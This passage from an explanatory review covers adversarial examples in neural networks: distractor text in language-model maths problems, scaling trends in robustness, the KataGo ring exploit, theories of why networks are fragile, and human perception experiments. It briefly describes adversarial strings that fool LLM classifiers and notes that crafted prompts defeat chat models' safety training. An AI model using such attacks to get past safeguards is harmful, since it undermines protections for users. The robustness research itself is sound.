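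These passages harmed performance more than the CatAttack sentences did, perhaps because they looked like part of the problem. They might mislead students for the same reason, so the result is not clear evidence of a weakness that people lack.

Reasoning seems to help in some other settings. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali word problems with distracting details. Accuracy fell by up to 41 points in ordinary models and by 14 to 20 points in reasoning models, which wrote about five times as much text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier piece of text influences the next, in a small reasoning model. The model gave far more weight to the distracting text when its answer was wrong. The extra weight may cause the mistakes, or it may be a sign that the model was already going wrong.

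### Whether size brings robustness

Larger language models are generally more capable, so they might also become harder to mislead without special effort. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* using two model families, the larger of which ranged from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion weights. They trained the models on simple classification tasks, such as detecting spam, and then added a short string of text to the inputs, chosen to cause a mistake.

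Larger models resisted the attack better on only some tasks. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the smallest model failed almost every time it was attacked and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often after one increase in model size of more than fiftyfold. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

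In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, but each example took so much more computation to process that they needed more computation overall. At every size tested, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computation. The attackers' advantage was smaller against larger models, so if the trend continues, defenders might eventually gain the advantage at sizes larger than Howe and colleagues tested. They also note that crafted prompts can defeat the safety training of even leading chat models.

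The benefit of size also depends on the kind of change. *FLUKE* (2025) measured how much small edits to school mathematics problems disrupted three versions of the Llama model. For spelling changes, the disruption score fell from 10% at 8 billion weights to 2% at both 70 billion and 405 billion. For rewording with negation, the scores at those sizes were 22%, 17% and 18%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also found diminishing returns from size, in this case for input text split into unusual pieces.

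### Opponents, users and chance

Most of these inputs are contrived, so whether they matter depends on who or what could produce them. Building the adversary took a great deal of computation, and nobody playing Go deliberately lets their stones be encircled unless they know about KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting it, although enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019.

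An opponent needs a reason to cause a failure and a way to find one. Spammers want to get past filters, and anyone can practise on a downloadable model as often as they like. The search may take a lot of work, but it only has to succeed once if other people can copy the result, as Go players did. People may also find a failure without a special program. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, writing as lightvector, recalled that people had first noticed the problem with rings in 2020 or 2021, before Wang and colleagues published their attack.

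Users can cause failures without meaning to, because they often include unnecessary details when they ask for help. A student might well ask whether the answer is around 175. Akimitsu did not need to search for passages that would defeat a particular model. The objection is therefore weak for language models, although the size of the effect in everyday use is unknown.

Chance will almost never produce a finely tuned pixel change, but it can produce unusual natural situations. According to Wu, a notable large ring turns up in top professional play only every few years, but if rings occurred in even 0.05% of games, a million games on a server would include about 500 with rings.

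Go textbooks contain other examples. In a pattern called *ishinoshita*, a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures some of the opponent's stones in return. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested a Go network on a problem from a book written for human players, in which Black can save a group this way. The network rated one position at 0.99 in White's favour, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers suggest that the pattern may be too rare in the training data.

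## What follows from an adversarial failure and what does not

An adversarial example shows that a network can be right about one input and wrong about another that is almost identical. It does not by itself show that the network has learned the wrong rule or will go wrong in everyday use. Another possible explanation is the geometry of inputs made of thousands of numbers, or a shortage of training data or weights.

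### The argument in steps

1. Training rewards a network for agreeing with the labels on a sample of inputs.
2. A small change to an input that the network gets right leaves the correct answer as it was.
3. The network's answer changes.
4. So the function that the network learned differs from the intended one, very close to data that it fits.

Steps 2 and 3 alone establish step 4, because two functions that give different answers to the same input are different functions. Step 1 explains how training could allow this difference, because the changed input was not in the sample and so had no effect on the loss. The conclusion leaves open how large the region of wrong answers is and how the network came to have it.

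Many people draw a stronger conclusion:

5. So the network has missed much of the world's variety and will fail in ordinary use.

This does not follow from step 4, since the changed picture may be one that no camera would take. Step 5 needs evidence that the two kinds of failure occur together.

### Who decides the correct answer

Researchers seldom ask anyone to label the changed picture. They assume that a small enough change cannot matter, and they differ over what counts as a failure. Write f(x) for the network's answer, c(x) for the correct one and x′ for the changed input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, list three definitions in use:

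- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the network has changed its answer
- f(x′) ≠ c(x), so its answer differs from the correct answer for the original
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so its answer is wrong for the changed input

Only f(x′) ≠ c(x′) establishes step 4. The definitions nearly always agree when the network is accurate and the changes are tiny. They disagree for a perfect classifier, which correctly changes its answer wherever a small change turns one thing into another.

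The correct label for a photograph is whatever people say it is, and a change within the size limit for adversarial perturbations sometimes alters what they say. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered the correct label, according to human judges, but not the network's answer. Some of the networks came with a valid mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter their answer, so they kept giving the original answer after it had become wrong. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this opposite failure more common.

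So step 2 has to be checked case by case. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues was unusually hard to fool, and step 2 failed for more than a quarter of the attacked pictures that did fool it. Much smaller changes can fool an unprotected network, so step 2 is hardly in doubt there.

### Errors in noisy pictures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) offer some support for step 5 in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect, given how often networks misclassify images with random noise added.

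Suppose someone adds random noise of typical size σ to every value in a picture, and the network misreads a share μ of the noisy copies. If the border between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error to the original picture is at

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% this is −2.33, so noise of size 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies themselves are much further away, at about σ√n for a picture with n values. That is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. One mistake in a hundred at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies a mistake about 24 times closer.

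Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to this prediction. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so assuming a flat border gives a rough estimate.

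On this evidence, adversarial examples and errors in heavy noise often lie in the same region of misclassified inputs. Ford and colleagues assume that noise, too, leaves the correct answer unchanged. The link doesn't extend to every kind of image corruption. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on images with noise or blur but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. With the most severe loss of contrast, it classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

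Another failure arose without anyone designing it. A network trained on noisy photographs classified 57% of very noisy test pictures correctly, but only 10% when the pictures came from compressed JPEG files, although people can barely see the difference between the two sets of pictures.

### Errors in new photographs

Unaltered photographs from a new source are a better test of ordinary use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, some artificial and some natural.

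Networks that do better on the standard test usually do better on new photographs too, which makes it hard to tell whether a defence has helped. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to ordinary networks, predicting accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard test)

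They then compared effective robustness under attack with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set from Recht's group. The correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.24 for artificial corruptions such as blur and simulated snow. How well a network resisted attacks therefore did not help predict how well it would perform on those photographs.

Adversarially trained networks were an exception on two collections of neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly from one another. They beat the prediction there by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions still did worse on the frames than their ordinary counterparts, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. One adversarially trained network also beat the prediction by 22.7 points on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects,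 and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on the rebuilt test from 8.6 points to 7.5.

These results count against using attacks to measure everyday reliability. They don't show that fragile networks are reliable, since the ordinary networks all lost accuracy on the rebuilt test as well. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the rebuilt test differs only mildly from the original.

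More recent results are also mixed. Earlier work had found that adversarial training makes networks cope less well with distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines shortcuts that work for most of the training data, 95% in one example, and finds that adversarial changes can also make networks cope better, but only under particular conditions.

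### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suspected that adversarial examples come from high dimension combined with a small error rate. They tested this on an artificial task with indisputable correct answers. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lay on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. The attack could move a point only along its own sphere, so step 2 was certain to hold.

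A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet the attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier of any kind gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

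Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. The reason is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap at a pole. In 500 dimensions, even a cap that covers 1% of the surface comes down to a height of about 0.10, so it is near most points. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. It assumes nothing about the classifier's design.

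High dimension explains why rare errors are close to every input, but not why errors occur. A simpler network is more revealing about why they do. It squares 500 rotated coordinates, multiplies each square by its own coefficient and compares the total with 1. It classifies every input correctly exactly when all the coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 ended up in that range. With a million training points, 325 were outside it, but their errors cancelled out so well that the estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰. When training started from coefficients that were all correct, it lowered the average loss and produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

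This network has a wrong rule, as step 4 implies, but step 5 does not hold for it. Someone who tested it on random points would in practice never see it fail.

Adversarial examples can be avoided even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that needs only a modest amount of data and is nearly perfect with or without an attack. It uses the distances between points, which are about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. A small change to a point hardly affects these distances.

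For real images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a possible set of errors that covers 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, that average distance was 1.3, so its error rate did not require it to be so fragile.

### Whether every classifier must fail

The theorem about spheres says nothing against a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved one that covers even perfect classifiers. They treat a picture with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube and make two assumptions:

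- The pictures in a category are spread out, with a probability density of at most U. (U is 1 if every value is completely random, and larger if the pictures are more alike.)
- The classifier assigns that category to at most half of the cube.

A random picture from the category is then either misclassified or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

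This includes a correction to the exponent by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The proof begins with the points that the classifier puts in other categories. These points fill at least half of the cube. When the cube has many dimensions, nearly all of it lies within a short distance of any set that large. The remaining points are safe, but they fill only a tiny volume, so a category with limited density cannot have many of its pictures there.

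With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. In a CIFAR-10 picture, ε = 1 allows a change of only 0.018 to every value. But U = 1 describes a category spread evenly over the whole cube, whose pictures would look like television static. If the category instead filled a smaller cube with sides half as long, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the full cube.

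Shafahi and colleagues point out this escape. They also tested whether high dimension itself makes classifiers easier to fool by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that doubling a digit's width doubles the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, just as it doubles the size of the picture as a whole. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool on the larger digits, which they attribute to weak training. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how a change is measured.

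Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how spread out real categories are, using photographs of seeds and food and a set of AI-generated images. Each category fit in a box of volume e^(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume shrank faster than the theorem allows. With these values, the guaranteed probability is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The volumes are rough because the researchers had to estimate them from dozens of altered copies of each picture.

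Yet higher resolution did make attacks easier. For one network, the average squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures fell about tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The theorem can't explain this trend, and the researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category is concentrated in a very small volume. The images that were measured seem to meet this condition, but the categories must also be far enough apart, which is very hard to check for real images.

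Human vision poses a further difficulty for any limit that applies to all classifiers. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to an earlier theorem of this type in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The theorem would limit people as well, yet people easily recognise many pictures that fool networks, so it cannot explain the difference. How immune people are is a matter for experiment. A defender could answer that the limit concerns larger changes, and that people are close to it while networks fall far short. That may be true, but then the theorem no longer explains why small changes fool networks. Also, for a perfect classifier, some of the points the theorem counts are pictures whose correct answer has changed, and these are not mistakes.

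The geometry of the networks is a more promising explanation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that many convolutional networks have adversarial examples when their weights are random. These networks have not learned anything, so a trained network's extreme sensitivity does not by itself prove that it learned a bad rule from its training data. Training may have failed to remove a sensitivity that was there from the start.

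Salvatore and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions in the set of inputs that a trained network confidently puts in one category. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of the same category take up about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture. For CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, the set for a caption of random letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Among 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attacks better, though even the most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the geometry that leaves networks open to attack is part of what is wrong with the learned rule, which also labels noise with confidence.

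### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues offer a different explanation, that learning a robust rule takes more examples than learning an accurate one. In their model, each example from one category is a fixed list θ of d numbers plus bell-curve noise, and each example from the other is −θ plus noise.

Suppose that d is 10,000, every number in θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a typical size of 5. A learner with only one labelled example can use it as an estimate of θ. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in the estimate and adds the results. The signal contributes about 10,000 to the total and the noise about 2,600, so more than 99% of the answers are right.

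But the numbers in the estimate are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who changes each input number by 0.25 in the worst direction shifts the total by 0.25 × 4 × 10,000 = 10,000, enough to cancel the signal. A learner who knew θ exactly would lose only 2,500 to the same attack, and one who averaged 25 examples would lose about 2,900.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid the problem in this model. When the noise grows as d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy takes on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the data form round clouds and that the learner doesn't know the centre beforehand.

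The result depends heavily on the kind of data. If every value is either −1 or 1, a classifier can round each one and undo any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a digit network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

There is good evidence that CIFAR-10 networks are short of data. Schmidt and colleagues trained one adversarially until it resisted attacks on nearly all of its training pictures, but it resisted them on only 47% of the test pictures. People's apparent immunity is also less of a problem for this explanation, because a limit on learning from a small sample does not apply to someone who has seen much more. Scarce data is not really an alternative to step 4, though, since the learner in the example is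 fragile because most of its estimate is wrong.

### Too few weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect fragility to the size of the network. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. A network with a small L is smooth, and no small change can move its output far. Fitting n examples normally takes about n weights. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n times d, where d is the number of dimensions. In general, a network with p weights that fits the data must have

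L ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

With a million examples in 100 dimensions, a network with a million weights has an L of at least about 10, while one with 100 million could bring it down to about 1. The law has three main assumptions:

- The network's outputs vary smoothly with its weights, and the weights are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all of them.
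- The labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than knowledge of the true pattern would allow.

The proof is a counting argument. A smooth function is almost constant on such inputs, so the chance that any particular smooth function matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to be likely to fit.

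Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the digit networks of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million weights. The law suggests 1 to 10 million weights if the digits effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions instead of 784. For ImageNet it suggests at least 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. They call this comparison "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows the right number of dimensions or the amount of randomness in the labels.

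*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to inputs that don't satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which show how far the proof is from practical cases. For 60,000 images of digits and 95% confidence, the theorem applies only if the network's average squared error is at least 0.63 below the noise level, on a scale where that level cannot exceed 1. The labels would have to be mostly random, whereas Bubeck and Sellke put the equivalent figure for digits at a couple of percent. Better constants might bring the theorem closer to practical cases.

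This law allows a large enough system to be smooth, so human vision is not a counterexample. Size is necessary but not sufficient, so a huge network can still be fragile. The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers could therefore avoid it by stopping training early, and they cite experiments in which this improved robustness.

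## Whether networks use real patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks learn patterns that do predict the correct answer in ordinary pictures, but that people do not notice or use. An attacker can reverse such a pattern without changing anything a person looks at. Training gives a network no reason to avoid these patterns, because any signal that predicts "cat" as well as an ear or a tail lowers the loss just as much. Explanations based on high-dimensional geometry, scarce data or small networks instead treat adversarial examples as something that training failed to get right.

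### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are simplest with two categories, where the correct label y is +1 or −1. A feature here is any function f that turns a picture into a number, whether or not a network uses it. Its values are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
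- A useful feature is robust if the average of the smallest value of y · f(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ, is at least γ, for some γ above zero.
- A useful feature is non-robust if that worst-case average is below zero.

Suppose a feature measuring the shape of the ears has an average y · f(x) of 0.6, and no allowed change moves it by more than 0.1. Its worst-case average is at least 0.5, so it is robust. Another feature adds up a faint pattern over thousands of pixels. Its average is 0.4, but an allowed change that follows the pattern can lower it by 2, so its worst-case average is −1.6. A network that adds the two features averages 1.0 on ordinary pictures, which is the right answer, and about −1.1 under attack, which is the wrong one.

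This is the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, with the added claim that the weights the attack exploits correspond to real patterns in the data.

### Pictures stripped of non-robust features

If non-robust features in the data make networks fragile, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody has a list of these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, to filter them out. For a training picture of a frog, for example, they took another training picture at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced similar activations in the network's last hidden layer, and labelled the result "frog". The new picture should contain whatever the robust network uses to recognise the frog. Everything else comes from the random picture and has no connection with the label.

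They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on normal pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The limits in the table are on the L2 norm of the change to a picture. A limit of 0.25 allows a typical change of only 0.0045 to each value in the picture.

| Training pictures and method | Accuracy, no attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
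|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Normal pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered by the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered by an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore does not always produce a network as fragile as the one in the top row. But filtering the pictures protected the network much less than adversarial training did. Distribution shift accounts for part of the gap, since the new network scored 62.5% at the smaller limit on unseen pictures filtered the same way.

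Later tests make this result look weaker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on networks trained on filtered pictures. Accuracy was about 19% at an L2 limit of 0.5 and 12% when each pixel could change by 4/255. Without the routine flipping and cropping of pictures during training, the 19% fell to 8%. The training data clearly affect how fragile a network is, but filtering them in this way leaves most of the fragility in place.

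### Pictures with labels that look wrong

To find out whether non-robust features are enough on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which visible features would be little or no help:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a new category for each training picture. In one version the choice was random. In the other it was always the next category on the list, so every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog".
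3. They changed each picture by at most 0.5 in the L2 norm, so that the ordinary network would put it in the new category.
4. They labelled the changed picture with the new category.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels, and tested it on normal pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks like normal pictures with wrong labels. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the normal test pictures correctly after training on the random labels and 43.7% after training on the next-category labels. Random guessing would get 10% right. On a set of ImageNet animals sorted into nine groups, the network got 87.9% and 64.4% right.

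The 43.7% is the most surprising of these results, because every bird in the training set was labelled "cat" and every picture labelled "bird" showed a car. A network that learned about wings and beaks would call a new bird a cat and score close to zero. Instead, the network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test pictures and the next-category label to only 16.2%. Only the faint changes that had made the first network mistake cars for birds could have taught the new network to recognise a bird, so those changes must contain something that also occurs in real pictures of birds. If they had exploited only a quirk of the first network, learning that quirk would not have helped the new network with normal pictures.

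When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, the new network behaved as one would naively expect, giving the correct label to 5.8% of the test pictures and the next-category label to 65.5%.

Shared non-robust features would also explain transfer, because networks trained separately on similar data would come to rely on the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the next-category pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. This result fits the explanation, although five designs is a small sample.

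### Leaks and copying

The journal Distill published other researchers' comments on these experiments, and replies to them, in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*.

One objection is that robust features can still give clues to the random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Before the attack, the feature is unrelated to the random labels. Afterwards, it averages +0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in those labelled "dog", which is a weak but correct clue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such clues could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

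The next-category version does not have this problem. If every cat has the label "dog", the feature is still about +0.9 in those pictures, so the network learns the wrong answer from it. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed this version partly for that reason. The objection weakens the 63.3% result as evidence, but not the 43.7% result.

Eric Wallace objected that the new network was just copying the first one, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but said it supports their view. A network that associates green with frogs might label a horse in a green field "frog". Another network trained on such labels would learn that green means frog, and would often be right about real frogs. Copying explains how the information reached the new network, but the information could help with normal pictures only if it was true of them.

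### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The attack searches for a change that makes one network assign an image to a particular wrong category while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the next-category experiment, limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255.

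| Result | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the changed pictures, gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the changed pictures, gives the next-category label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The adversarial examples fooled their target network almost every time but rarely fooled another network. A network trained on them learned only what a person would have learned from the pictures and labels. Some adversarial examples therefore come from the quirks of a single network.

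With the standard attack, the new network followed the visible content more often (40.4%) than the hidden patterns (23.7%), the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How heavily a network relies on non-robust features seems to depend on how the attacker made the changes.

Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Bubeck and Sellke describe this danger of fitting noisy labels.

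Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the other causes will not be enough. They add that Nakkiran's examples support the link with transfer, since networks learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer. This answers the counterexample well, but it makes the claim more modest than the original paper's title.

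It is harder to dismiss Nakkiran's objection that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, so their existence reveals nothing about the data. Any robust feature can be made non-robust by adding a quantity that is always zero in real pictures but that a tiny change can make large. The sum predicts the label as well as the original feature did. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a similar construction. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, and rely on their experiment to rule it out. An attack on such a feature would alter only the added quantity, which is useless in real pictures, so a network trained on the changed pictures would not have scored 43.7%. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition that networks use real patterns.

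Nakkiran points out that an attacker who could alter training pictures imperceptibly could exploit this to make a network confuse its categories, even if every label stayed correct. Based on figures from Ilyas and colleagues, the trained network would give 43.7% of normal pictures the wrong label the attacker chose, such as "bird" for a cat.

### Other kinds of training

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful in more than one kind of training. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from pictures alone:

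- In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture.
- In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches.
- In diffusion, it learns to remove noise.

They trained networks with each of the four methods on pictures filtered to keep either robust or non-robust features. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with normal pictures. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On a harder set of 200 categories, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with supervised learning and 0.14 with diffusion.

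Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network, rather than a supervised one, also transferred poorly. They gave 60.0% accuracy in contrastive learning but only 18.7% in supervised learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

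The results show convincingly that the training method affects which fragile patterns a network learns. They are weaker evidence that the patterns are unreal. A network trained to fill in missing patches gains little from learning a pattern too faint to see, however well that pattern predicts the label. The final classifier also learned from the filtered pictures, whose visible content does not match their labels, so a network that had learned mainly visible content gave it few features that could predict those labels. The test may therefore partly measure how prominent a pattern is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that the changes in the mislabelled pictures work by combining useful features whose directions overlap inside the network.

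### Tests on people

If attacks alter something that is really in the pictures, people might respond to it slightly too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer that imitates the blurring of the eye to each of ten networks, then made changes that fooled all ten at once. Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns, and had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The changes, as large as 32 of the 255 brightness steps, were visible, but the pictures still clearly showed the same things.

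People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same change applied upside down. With cats and dogs, this was true of 22 of the 35 people tested. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design and number of participants.

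Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which neither of the two available answers was right, such as an aeroplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog. People chose the attacker's intended category significantly more than half the time, so the changes did more than degrade the pictures. With no time limit, people generally recognised the altered pictures correctly.

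Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of between 2 and 16 brightness steps. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two almost identical versions of a picture and could look for as long as they liked. In the most careful experiment, the two versions were altered towards different categories. People might have to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and elsewhere in the experiment which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the clearer picture could not explain correct answers to both questions.

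With changes of 2 steps, people chose the version that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The average bias was small, about 0.18 times the spread between people. A network that was not used to make the changes chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four sizes of change, people's bias was between 5 and 7 points.

Adversarial changes affect people too, but the effect is tiny compared with that on networks. It is also unclear what people were responding to. Changes made with one type of network followed the edges in a picture more closely, and people found those changes more convincing. A faint extra edge may be a visible feature shifted slightly, as in Goh's objection, so these results do not show that people use non-robust features.

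Claims about meaningless images need more caution. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often predict a network's label for such an image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. In one experiment with 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants did better than chance, but participants agreed with the network on only 10% of images, compared with 2% by guessing. Agreement also depended on the other labels on offer. In a test with four labels per image, agreement fell to 28.5% when the alternatives were things with similar visible features, compared with 25% by guessing. For example, "table lamp" was an alternative for an orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano".

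### Knowledge or artefact

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the dispute to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two claims predict different colours after that date. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has led people to see green things as alike because this helped their ancestors survive. Buckner replies that this is a reason to trust human categories, but not to think that all others will fail. A network might start from different categories and make better predictions with them.

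A pattern can also predict well without being part of the thing it predicts. A lens flare reliably indicates a bright light, but the glowing disc in the photo was not in the scene. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts and argues that researchers need a theory of the ones that deep networks produce. People who know how an artefact arises can use it as good evidence instead of being misled by it.

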